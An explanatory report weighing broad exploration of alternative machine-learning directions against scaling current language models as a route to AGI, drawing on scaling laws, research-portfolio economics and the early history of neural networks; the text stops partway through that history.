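# Broad exploration of machine-learning research versus scaling current methods as a route to AGI

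## The question and the ideas it rests on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means an AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. Most of the money and talent now aimed at AGI goes into large language models, which learn to predict text and then practise tasks by trial and error. Smaller groups work on other kinds of systems. Energy-based models score how well a candidate answer fits a question and search for the answer with the best score. Meta-learning has a machine find the learning procedure that people would otherwise write by hand. Evolutionary methods make random changes to a population of programs or networks and keep the better ones. Each is a separate research direction, meaning it differs from the current approach in architecture (how the network is laid out), training objective (what counts as success) or learning rule (how the network changes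 after a mistake).

Would researchers with a fixed budget of compute, money and time find better methods for AGI if they devoted more of it to these less-funded directions? Because the budget is fixed, giving more to one direction leaves less for another. The alternative is scaling, which means applying more compute and data to the current approach and making routine refinements to it.

The question is where the next unit of the budget should go. Suppose a funder has 100 units and has already committed 95 to scaling. Someone who thinks language models deserve most of the money may still want the 96th unit to go elsewhere, because the first units spent on a neglected direction may teach more than another unit spent on a crowded one. But a single unit may be too little to learn anything from if a method's advantages appear only in large, expensive runs. A direction's test cost is the amount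 a funder must spend on it before anyone can tell whether it beats the current approach.

### How a current language model is made

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A neural network computes its output through a long series of additions and multiplications involving adjustable numbers called parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer's distinctive part, attention, lets the computation at each token draw on the tokens before it.

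Training starts with pretraining on a very large body of text and code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate", which is about 0.7 if the probability was one half and 2.3 if it was one tenth. The average over many tokens is the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Backpropagation then works backwards through the network to find whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would have reduced the loss. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, and the cycle repeats. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, was pretrained on 33 trillion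 tokens this way.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the publication Transformer, describes the form that now dominates. The model attempts tasks with answers that a program can check, such as coding problems and mathematical proofs. Successes earn a reward, and training adjusts the model towards whatever earned it. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge and the later stages let it use that knowledge.

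How much each stage contributes is disputed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Yet the loss figures in the same post show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later stages. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out that pretraining loss by definition ignores those stages. The formulas below all concern pretraining, so they cover only part of what makes a current model useful.

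### Compute and scaling laws

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters active for each token times the number of tokens in the training data. The factor is six because, for each token, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and the backward pass takes twice as many operations. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the AI company Magic, applies the formula to several models. For DeepSeek V4 Pro it gives 6 × 48.9 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

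A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute, data or model size grows. For compute, the usual form is

L(C) = L0 + a·C^(−b)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. L0 is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute is used, because no model can predict text perfectly. The constant a sets the size of the part that compute can remove, and b, the scaling exponent, sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) fits the same form, with different symbols, to the lowest loss at each level of compute. The curve therefore describes well-tuned runs, and a run with a badly chosen model size or learning rate lands above it.

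In small experiments, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated a loss floor of 1.9 and measured an exponent of 0.093. With that exponent, doubling the compute multiplies the gap between a model's loss and the floor by 2^(−0.093), or about 0.94, so a loss of 2.9 falls to 2.84. The paper quotes an exponent of 0.154 for the 2022 Chinchilla study, which used different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens. At that rate, doubling the compute removes about 10 percent of the gap instead of 6. Halving the gap takes roughly 90 times the compute at the higher exponent and 1,700 times at the lower one.

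Those are steep prices, but a funder knows roughly how well the resulting model will perform. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from runs about 10,000 times smaller, according to a passage of its technical report quoted in *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023). No neglected direction offers funders comparable predictability over such a large range of scale, and this is an advantage of scaling apart from how good the models are.

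This predictability has limits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, classes the law as a local empirical model because its slope differs between experimental regimes. The exponent is also sensitive to how the curve is fitted. When *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted six models from the open Pythia family, leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two. Loss is also not a direct measure of ability. Raschka finds it fascinating how well the two still correlate, but Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

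A scaling law also holds only for one training method, and a better method can shift the whole curve. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss on a fixed body of code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. OpenAI plotted its figures against dates, which alone cannot separate the effect of more compute from that of a better method. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training FLOP.

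### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare a new idea with a bigger budget by expressing the idea's benefit in terms of compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to do this. Researchers measure a model's performance at compute C with and without the new technique, then estimate C′, the compute the old method would need to match the performance with the technique. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ divided by C.

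Suppose the current approach needs 10^25 FLOP to reach some level of loss and a new method needs only 10^24. For a laboratory using the current approach with 10^24 FLOP, switching to the new method is then equivalent to getting ten times more compute. At an exponent of 0.093, either change closes 19 percent of the gap between the loss and its floor. The two gains multiply, so making both changes increases effective compute a hundredfold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the same calculation to the whole field, multiplying training compute growth of about 4.5 times a year by efficiency improvements of about threefold a year to get more than tenfold annual growth in effective compute.

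Magic matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP, for roughly half a million dollars. It spent about $4 million on a larger run, and estimates from its scaling laws that an equally capable model would cost more than $100 million to train with DeepSeek's recipe.

The multiplier can vary widely between tests, though. Magic's gain over DeepSeek V4 Pro was 45-fold on recent research papers and 127-fold on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Davidson and colleagues found that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human examples and preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900-fold for following instructions but no gain on many other language tests. More compute tends to improve results on all kinds of tests, so a tenfold gain on one test can be worth less than ten times the compute. The gain may also depend on the size of the training run, so Gundlach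 and colleagues treat it as a function of compute.

### What a better method could mean

A better method for AGI might reach the same ability with less compute or less data. Compute-equivalent gain measures savings in compute well but savings in data poorly. The Transformer article illustrates a gap in data use by comparing its writer, who needed 50 hours of supervised driving before a driving test, with the system in Waymo's driverless cars, which has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions more in simulation. The comparison somewhat understates the data people need, since evolution and years of ordinary life had prepared the writer for those 50 hours. Still, where data is scarce, a method that needs a thousandth of the data could matter more than one that needs a tenth of the compute.

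Or a better method might reach an ability that the current approach cannot reach at all. Then no amount of compute C′ would let the old method catch up, and the ratio C′/C has no finite value. An outside observer would find it hard to tell the two cases apart. Patel's essay is a debate between two invented characters, and the sceptic calculates that an AI able to write a good scientific paper would need 10^35 FLOP and 100,000 times more data than was available. That is formally a claim about efficiency, but nobody could have obtained that much compute and data, so in practice it was a claim of impossibility.

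Such claims have held up poorly. *Shots on Goal*, a personal survey of twelve proposed paths to AGI, declared the scaling path dead after the launch of GPT-5, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has since fallen faster than before. Language models' recent failures at a task are not enough to show that they can never do it.

Opinion falls into roughly three positions.

The first view is that scaling current methods is enough to reach AGI. Magic holds that pretraining, reinforcement learning on agent tasks and the ability to handle very long inputs are enough to automate AI research. Patel, giving his own view at the end of his 2023 debate, put a 70 percent probability on reaching AGI by 2040 through "scaling + algorithmic progress + hardware advances". Supporters can cite the scaling curves and the Bitter Lesson, Rich Sutton's argument that general methods that exploit more computation tend to beat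 designs based on human insight. Even if this view is right, other research directions could still make AGI cheaper or bring it earlier.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks the second position, that scaling also needs one or two new ideas, may be right. He told an interviewer that existing techniques might scale up to AGI with some innovation, and put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50 percent. Where those ideas would come from is a separate question. A laboratory that works on language models might find them itself, or it might take them from another research direction and keep its lead, which this report calls absorption.

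The third position is that AGI needs a different paradigm. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants systems that learn an abstract model of how the world works. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, wants systems that learn from their own experience without imitating people. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, wants to combine language models with symbolic reasoning. All three think something is missing, but they disagree about what it is. For a funder, this disagreement matters as much as the agreement, because it can be likely that AGI needs some alternative and still unlikely that any particular one will work.

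### Where scaling ends and a new direction begins

The answer depends on what counts as scaling. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) uses "scale up" to mean more compute, matching increases in parameters and data, and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Under this narrow definition, almost every improvement to language models counts as a new method, so the record of new methods looks very strong.

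In practice, laboratories that scale current methods also refine them. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the open model recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The effects were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold. These gains came from refinements such as better filtering of web pages, rescaling the signals inside the network and adjusting how the learning rate changes over time. The models were still transformers trained by gradient descent to predict the next token. Patel and Han add that the recipe changes mattered chiefly because they made larger runs possible, by keeping training stable and within the limits of memory.

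Refinements are also easy to test. Magic trains three models across a hundredfold range of compute for each proposed change, and keeps the change if the fitted curve suggests it will help at scale. Its overall gain came from multiplying together the gains from tens of such changes. An energy-based model or an evolved learning rule is harder to fit into an existing training recipe, and its supporters may have to work out how to tune and enlarge it before a comparison is informative. For these reasons, routine refinement belongs on the scaling side of the budget.

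This makes the test harder for the alternatives, since current methods will keep improving while they are developed. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, while *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a threefold figure. Suppose a rival method would be ten times as efficient as today's language models but would take two years to develop. Over those two years the current approach would improve ninefold at the lower rate and 36-fold at the higher one, so the rival would arrive about level or well behind. The rival would do better if it could use the same refinements, and it could surely use some of them, since cleaner text helps any system that learns from text.

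Scaling can also be defined too broadly. If it includes everything that ends up in a language model, exploration can never get credit for an idea that language models adopt. Reinforcement learning, for example, was DeepMind's main bet before the transformer existed and is now a standard stage in making a language model. An idea should be credited to the direction that developed it, up to the point where the current approach adopts it.

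Gundlach and colleagues found some experimental support for the distinction between refinements and new architectures. When they removed the later refinements from a modern transformer, its scaling exponent barely changed. When they replaced the transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time, the exponent was clearly worse. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so the distinction is more secure as a working definition than as a law about which ideas matter.

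## How a fixed research budget should be divided, in theory

Economists, statisticians and philosophers have all studied how to divide effort among uncertain options, mostly without AI in mind. In their models, it is better to try many directions when a trial is cheap and one big success would be enough, and to concentrate on a few when trials are expensive or a half-funded effort achieves almost nothing. Much of the disagreement over exploration and scaling is about which situation machine learning is in.

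### Why uncertainty rewards variety

A laboratory that tries ten ways of training a model will usually build its product with one of them, whereas an investor who buys ten shares collects the return on all ten. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) treats this difference as the distinctive feature of research. If two teams produce results worth x1 and x2, society gains max(x1, x2), so the weaker result adds nothing.

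If two research directions each have an even chance of being worth 0 or 10, each is worth 5 on average. A funder who tries both and keeps the better one gets 10 unless both fail, which happens a quarter of the time, so the pair is worth 7.5 on average. If each direction instead has a one-in-four chance of being worth 20 and is otherwise worth nothing, each still averages 5, but the pair is worth 8.75. The riskier pair is worth more because the funder benefits from the larger successes and loses only the price of the trial on a failure. If the two directions always succeed or fail together, the pair is worth no more than one direction alone.

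Research payoffs vary very widely. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations earned between 48 and 93 percent of the profits in the samples studied. Scherer also simulated research as throwing darts at a board with 100 payoffs, most of them small and a few enormous. A throw earned about $7,000 on average, and hitting the same payoff twice added nothing. When each throw cost $4,000 or less, it paid to make at least 100 throws, the largest number simulated. When the cost rose to near break-even, the best number was between 15 and 40.

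The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, is a famous case of deliberately funding several approaches at once. According to Scherer, officials began with five methods of producing the bomb material, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. Their ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 they counted centrifuges among the best prospects, but within a year they had cancelled the centrifuge plant. If they had funded only their favourite, they could easily have chosen the wrong one. But speed was worth almost any price to this wartime project, and most research budgets are tighter.

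### Trying options together or in turn

The economist Richard Nelson illustrated the trade-off in 1961 with a numerical example about fighter aircraft, which Scherer retells. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 0.4 probability of being a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise it is a poor design, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. Building one prototype and finishing it regardless costs $90 million and takes 58 months on average. Building two at once and finishing the better one costs $88 million and takes 50.8 months on average.

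The extra prototype saves more than it costs because it raises the chance of having a good design from 40 to 64 percent. A third raises it only to 78 percent and increases the average cost to $90.8 million. Nelson found that three prototypes were still the best choice if each month of delay cost $1 million.

Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of building prototypes one after another and stopping at the first good one. With a limit of three prototypes, that plan costs only $80.4 million but takes 65.7 months. Parallel work mainly saves time, and on these figures it is worth the extra money if each month saved is worth more than about half a million dollars. The two approaches can also be combined by running several projects at once in successive rounds. In another set of calculations, Scherer gave every project a 1 percent chance of success and found that two rounds were much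 more profitable than a single large round, but that a third and fourth added little.

In an earlier memorandum for the research institute RAND, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) argues that parallel projects make most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which route is best, and a prototype is cheap compared with the whole system. AGI research meets the first two conditions. The third depends on whether a small training run can serve as a prototype by showing how good the method would be at full size.

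### Which option to try first

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out the best order in which to try options, which he modeled as closed boxes. Opening a box costs c and reveals a prize X, and the searcher knows the probability of each possible prize beforehand. The searcher may stop at any point and keeps only the best prize found.

Weitzman proved that a single number for each box is enough to find the best policy. This reservation value, z, is the solution of

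c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the prize exceeds z, counted as zero when the prize is worth less than z. A searcher who already held a prize worth exactly z would therefore expect to gain as much from opening the box as it costs to open. The best policy is to open boxes in descending order of z and stop once the best prize found so far exceeds the z of every box still closed.

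The rule can put a project first even when it is more expensive, riskier and worse on average than the alternative. In Weitzman's example of this, a firm wants a cheaper way to make a product and has two technologies to investigate. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Leaving aside interest and development time, alpha's reservation value is 70, since 0.5 × (100 − 70) = 15, while omega's is 140, since 0.2 × (240 − 140) = 20. So the firm should start with omega. If omega succeeds, the firm doesn't have to pay for alpha, and if it fails, the firm can still develop alpha. Weitzman's own calculation includes interest and a longer wait for omega, and omega still comes first, but only narrowly, with an expected value of 56.3 against 55.9 for starting with alpha.

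*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives a later explanation of the rule. If every box were free to open but its prize were capped at its reservation value, the average of the best capped prize would be an upper limit on what any search policy can earn on average in the original problem. The cap lowers each box's average prize by exactly c, so it replaces the cost of opening the box.

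Weitzman's result is the best theoretical support for long shots, but it holds only if the searcher can go on to the next box. If the firm could afford only one of the two technologies, it should choose alpha, which is worth 55.5 on its own, compared with 19.7 for omega. A funder is in the same position if pursuing one unlikely direction would use up most of the budget and leave too little to fall back on the current approach.

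### Dropping the weaker half

Opening a box reveals its contents immediately, but tests of learning methods are noisier because results vary with the random starting point, the choice of tasks and the skill of whoever tunes the system. Statisticians call the problem of finding the best option with a limited number of noisy tests fixed-budget best-arm identification. A player divides n pulls among K slot machines, or "arms", with unknown average payouts and must then name the one with the highest average.

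Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013), in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, proposed a simple procedure that later work calls sequential halving. It divides the budget equally among log2(K) rounds, where K is the number of options. Each round tests all the remaining options equally, then drops the half with the worse results. Suppose there are 16 research directions and 64 units of money, which gives each of the four rounds 16 units. Every direction gets 1 unit in the first round, the best eight then get 2 each, the best four get 4 each, and the last two get 8 each. The two finalists receive 15 units each in total, whereas an equal split would have given every direction 4.

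Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues (2023), in *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances*, quote the guarantee that Karnin and colleagues proved for payouts with similar amounts of noise:

P(wrong choice) ≤ 3·log2(K)·exp(−n / (8·H2·log2(K)))

H2 measures how hard the problem is. It is the largest value obtained by ranking the options from best to worst and dividing each option's rank by the square of its gap from the best. The bound on the error falls exponentially as the budget grows. But because the gaps are squared, halving every gap quadruples the budget the player needs for the same guarantee. With 16 options on a scale from 0 to 1, and 15 of them trailing the best by 0.5, the formula gives a budget of about 11,000 pulls to guarantee an error rate of 5 percent. If they trail by 0.25, it gives about 45,000. Actual error rates are usually well below such guarantees,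 but the pattern holds. A player with a small budget can find a tenfold improvement but will often miss a 10 percent one.

A funder may be satisfied with an option that is almost as good as the best. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) proves a similar guarantee for choosing any option within a set distance of the best, so near-ties at the top no longer make the problem hard. Lalitha and colleagues also improve the procedure, by giving more of each round's tests to the options with noisier results.

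Broad search also requires extra trials that no procedure can avoid. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that when the difficulty of the problem isn't known in advance, finding the best of K options takes, in some cases, about log(K) times as many trials as it would if the difficulty were known. This is on top of the trials added by having more options to test. A funder who can rule out hopeless directions beforehand reduces both.

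In machine learning, halving is weakest in the first round because it assumes that an option's average result in early trials will match its average later. A method whose advantage grows with the size of the run may look mediocre at 1 unit and be the best at 50, but halving would drop it in the first round. Magic partly addresses this by testing each change at three model sizes and projecting the curve, which ranks ideas by their likely value at scale. This works only if the three sizes are large enough for the trend to show.

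### A worked budget

The numbers in this example are invented. A funder has a budget B of 100 units, and the baseline is to spend all of it on scaling. Alternatively, the funder could first test n other directions at a cost of c each, then spend the rest on scaling, using a new method if the tests find one. Each direction independently has a probability p = 0.02 of offering a compute-equivalent gain of k = 10.

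Under a scaling law, each doubling of compute closes the same fraction of the remaining gap in loss, so it makes sense to average the logarithm of effective compute. Its expected change after n tests is

ln(1 − nc/B) + [1 − (1 − p)^n]·ln k

The first part, which is negative, is the loss from having less left for scaling. The second part is the probability that at least one test succeeds, multiplied by the logarithm of the gain. Raising e to the power of their sum gives the result as a multiple of the baseline.

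| Plan | Budget left for scaling | Chance of finding a winner | Result, as a multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tests at a cost of 1 | 80 | 33% | 1.72 |
| 46 tests at a cost of 1 | 54 | 61% | 2.18 |
| 10 tests at a cost of 5 | 50 | 18% | 0.76 |
| 20 tests at a cost of 1 that reveal one winner in five | 80 | 8% | 0.96 |

When tests are cheap, the funder should run many of them. At a cost of 1 per test, the best number is 46, so almost half the budget goes to directions that each have a 98 percent chance of failing. At a cost of 5, the same directions are a bad investment, because ten tests use half the budget and there is a more than 80 percent chance that all ten fail.

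For a single test, ln(1 − c/B) is close to −c/B, which gives a simple rule. A first test pays roughly when

p·ln k > c/B

Here p·ln k is 0.046. For a test that costs 1, c/B is 0.01, well below that, and for one that costs 5 it is 0.05, just above. The condition is harder to meet for later tests because the budget has shrunk and an earlier test may already have found a winner.

Weitzman's formula gives the same result. For a box that holds either a reward R or nothing, the reservation value is R − c/p, where c is the cost of opening the box and p is the probability that it holds the reward. With the reward measured as ln 10, or 2.30, and the cost as a share of the budget, the reservation value is 1.80 at a cost of 1 and −0.20 at a cost of 5. The funder should leave a box closed if its reservation value is negative.

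The calculation so far assumes perfect tests. Suppose instead that a small test detects only one winner in five, perhaps because the others show their advantage only in larger runs. The probability that a test finds a winner falls from 0.02 to 0.004, p·ln k falls to 0.009, and even a test costing 1 is no longer worth running. Missing four winners in five has the same effect on the rule as a fivefold rise in cost. The case for exploration therefore depends on the cost of a test that can recognise a good method, and a funder can't make exploration worthwhile just by making the tests smaller.

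The choice of the logarithm also affects whether the plan with ten expensive tests is worthwhile. That plan leaves the funder with half the baseline 82 percent of the time and five times the baseline 18 percent of the time. The average outcome is 1.32 times the baseline, so a funder who cared only about average compute would accept the plan. The logarithm suits a laboratory that gets only one result, because each extra unit of compute is worth less to it than the last. A government or foundation that funds many separate laboratories spreads the risk and can reasonably take more of it.

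The funder can also do slightly better by running the 20 cheap tests one at a time and stopping at the first winner. This raises the result from 1.72 to about 1.79, not counting the time lost.

### What could set the odds and the size of the gain

Nobody can observe p directly, but one can estimate it roughly from expert opinion about the whole field. Demis Hassabis puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about even, Transformer reports. If that is the chance of a single missing idea, and the idea is equally likely to lie in any of 25 directions, each direction has a probability of 0.02. But the 25 is a guess, and the calculation leaves out ideas that nobody plans to pursue. The past success rate of neglected directions is another guide, though a poor one if people remember the successes better than the failures.

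The usual evidence for the size of k is the human brain. People become fluent and knowledgeable with several orders of magnitude less data than a language model needs, using roughly as much power as a light bulb. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, a forum post on AI risk, calls the brain an existence proof that such efficient learning is possible. If so, the gain from finding it might be far more than tenfold. If k is 1,000 instead of 10, the plan of ten tests at a cost of 5 gives 1.77 times the baseline instead of 0.76.

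*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on why brains and artificial networks learn so differently, argues that most of the enormous stream of data a child's eyes and ears take in is redundant, so the size of the stream doesn't show, as some people claim, that humans need a lot of data to learn. People who are deaf or blind miss a large part of the stream, and their general reasoning ability is often normal.

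A better reply is that the comparison leaves out evolution. A baby's brain is the product of a search that lasted hundreds of millions of years, which one commenter on the forum post gives as a reason not to expect quick progress. How much this weakens the argument depends on what evolution passed on. If it passed on knowledge, evolution was a kind of pretraining, and a fair comparison must add its data to the child's. The human advantage might then be much smaller. If it mainly passed on a good way of learning, the advantage is real, but evolution needed an immense search to find that way of learning, which is a reason to expect a low p or a high c.

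The size of the genome favours the second reading. Human DNA has about three billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, while GPT-3's parameters take up hundreds of gigabytes. DNA can hold a learning procedure and some built-in preferences, but it is far too small to hold a large trained network. Researchers also don't have to repeat evolution's search, because they can study the result.

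Studying the brain has not produced much for machine learning so far. According to the essay, researchers have proposed many learning rules that a brain could plausibly use, but none has beaten backpropagation. It also finds that artificial networks are about as data-efficient as people or animals in narrow, like-for-like comparisons. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist interviewed by Transformer, doubts that people are better learners in general. He suspects that we are better at learning what matters in a human world, which would make the brain a poor guide to how fast a machine could learn protein folding.

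The brain's low power consumption is even weaker evidence, because much of that efficiency may come from the brain's physical construction, which a new training method running on today's chips would not reproduce.

Even if the gap in efficiency is real, a funder can't infer from it which alternatives to explore. The essay itself proposes training extremely large networks on small, varied datasets with very high learning rates, which would be a big change in method but would still mean training a neural network by gradient descent. The brain gives some reason to think that k could be large, but very little reason to raise p for any particular alternative.

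### Why a field may explore less than it should

A single funder could follow these rules, but a research field has no single funder, and its members can all make sensible choices that add up to a poor division of effort. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued this in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) with a story about chemists who all want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They agree that one of two methods is more promising, so they all use it, and none of them has found the structure.

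Kitcher's model shows when they should have split up. Suppose that n workers on method i succeed with a probability of p_i(1 − e^(−rn)). Here p_i is the method's promise with unlimited workers, and r is how quickly it responds to extra ones. The two methods never both succeed. With N workers in total, the best number to put on method 1 is

n = (rN + ln p1 − ln p2) / 2r

With 100 workers, an r of 0.05, and two methods with promises of 0.6 and 0.3, the best split puts 57 workers on the more promising method and 43 on the other. This gives the community an 83 percent chance of success, compared with 60 percent if everyone uses the more promising method. The split is better because the 58th worker on the more promising method would add less than the 43rd on the other. If r is ten times smaller, so that the methods respond more slowly to added workers, crowding hardly matters and all 100 should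 join the more promising method.

The answer changes again if a method needs a critical mass of workers. Kitcher also considers methods on which the first workers achieve little, the next ones a lot, and the last ones little again. If fewer than half the workers are enough to achieve most of what a method can offer, the community should divide and pursue both methods, but if a method could make good use of everyone, the community should not divide. Defenders of scaling can fairly say that frontier training could use the whole community's resources, because its returns depend on very large single runs. Defenders of breadth can say that a new direction needs only a small group in its early stages. Both could be right, since a few people may be enough to develop an idea that takes many chips to exploit.

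Someone still has to choose the less promising method. Kitcher's example is the geologist Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical calculations seemed to rule it out. His decision to continue may have been good for geology even if it was unreasonable for him.

The pursuit of profit also distorts how research effort is divided. Acemoglu (2012), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, compares a technology that people use now with an alternative that may replace it later. Improving the current technology earns money at once, while improving the alternative earns nothing until people switch, and by then somebody else may have built on the improvement and taken the profit. Society benefits from that later work but the original inventor does not, so inventors put too little effort into the alternative. Kortum (2012), in *Comment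 on "Diversity and Technological Progress"*, sums up the puzzle by asking why electric cars were not better by then.

In Acemoglu's simplest model, one scientist divides a unit of time between the current technology and an alternative. In an illustrative case, the alternative has an even chance of taking over, and a rival has an even chance of improving on the scientist's work first. Each improvement adds 20 percent to quality, and the chance of success rises with the square root of the time spent. The scientist then gives about 4 percent of the time to the alternative. A planner who counted everyone's benefits would give it about 11 percent, which still leaves most of the time for the current technology. As it becomes certain that a rival will overtake the scientist, the scientist's share for the alternative falls to zero, but the planner's does not.

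This model applies poorly to AI ideas that are close to ready, because a laboratory with a clearly better learning method could use it immediately, without waiting for public taste to change, and could keep the details secret. The model fits better where a direction needs many years of published groundwork that any competitor can use. Acemoglu also suggests that having researchers with different skills, beliefs and tastes would be a partial remedy, because some of them will work on the alternative whatever it pays.

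Dasgupta and Maskin find that rival teams choose projects that are too similar. When a team moves away from its rival's approach, the rival becomes more likely to succeed if the team fails. This benefits society, but only the rival is rewarded for that success, so the team has too little reason to move. In the same winner-takes-all setting, rivals may also spend too much and take too much risk. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* likewise concludes that competing firms can duplicate too much of one another's work. These findings are consistent if a field spends too much in total but on too few approaches. In that case, the remedy is to move money from duplicated work to neglected work, and a bigger research budget would not help much.

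Researchers should not necessarily seek novelty for its own sake. In *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) re-examined an influential model in which scientists seemed to help the community by avoiding others' approaches. They found errors in the argument and showed that deliberately seeking new approaches is not always the best strategy. Acemoglu also warns historians that a neglected technology's later success does not show that funding more such technologies would have been a good bet at the time.

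### When the assumptions fail

The worked budget's most generous assumption is that the directions are independent. Many alternatives to the current approach could share a weakness, such as training poorly on today's chips. Suppose there is only a one-in-ten chance that alternatives of this kind can work at all, and that if they can, each has a one-in-five chance of being the tenfold winner. Each direction still has a 0.02 probability of being the winner, but 20 tests at a cost of 1 now give the same result as scaling, 1.00 times the baseline instead of 1.72. The best plan is to make about seven tests, for a result of 1.12. After seven failures, the most likely explanation is that none of these alternatives can work. A funder should therefore choose directions that would fail for different reasons, rather than ten variations on one idea.

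Related directions do have one advantage, because testing one teaches something about the others. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should therefore open such a box early, but he found no simple rule for this. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) adapts the method by recalculating every reservation value after each box is opened, using what the search has revealed so far.

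The funder also doesn't know p. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) found that a reservation-value rule remains optimal when the searcher learns the odds along the way, for a large class of ways of learning. This supports using a rule of this form but doesn't supply the numbers. In the worked example, a fivefold error in p is enough to change whether the funder should explore at all.

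Treating the payoff as a single event probably undervalues exploration, because a better learning method would also be useful in every later budget. If the funder expects ten more budgets of the same size and can use the discovery in all of them, B in the rule should include them all, and a test costing 5 easily passes the rule. Gains from different directions might also combine. If the gains from all successful tests multiplied together, 20 cheap tests would be worth 2.01 times the baseline instead of 1.72.

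Delay reduces the value of exploration, because k measures the new method's advantage on the day it is ready. If the current approach improves ninefold in the meantime, a tenfold advantage today falls to about 1.1. Then p·ln k is only 0.002, and no test in the example would be worth making. Directions that can use the current approach's refinements should therefore be given a higher k than equally promising ones that cannot.

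In Weitzman's model, the searcher earns nothing until the search ends. Laboratories that scale current methods can sell the resulting AI models while the search continues. Weitzman noted that income during the search could, in extreme cases, overturn his rule and make it best to start with a cheap, low-risk project that pays a modest income, even if it is unlikely to be the final choice. Frontier training is expensive, but it does bring in income, which can pay for later exploration. By this reasoning, someone who expects another approach to succeed in the end could still favor scaling first.

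## What the history of AI shows about neglected directions

Neural networks are the basis of almost all AI research today, but for about forty years most of the field considered them a poor bet. People who want a broader search often cite this history. They argue that a funder who backed only the favourite approach in 1990 would have missed the technology behind current language models, and that today's funders could be making the same mistake. The history is also evidence about p, the probability that a neglected direction beats the current approach, which was the hardest number to estimate in the worked budget.

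### How neural networks lost favour and returned

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned by adjusting the weight it gave to each input. It added up the weighted inputs and output 1 if the total exceeded a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book about what such devices could not compute. A standard example of a task the perceptron can't do is to output 1 only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Either input alone must produce a 1, so each weight must exceed t. The output must be 0 when both inputs are off and the total is zero, so t can't be negative. The two weights together therefore exceed t, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on. An extra layer between input and output solves the problem, but researchers at the time had no widely known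 way to train one.

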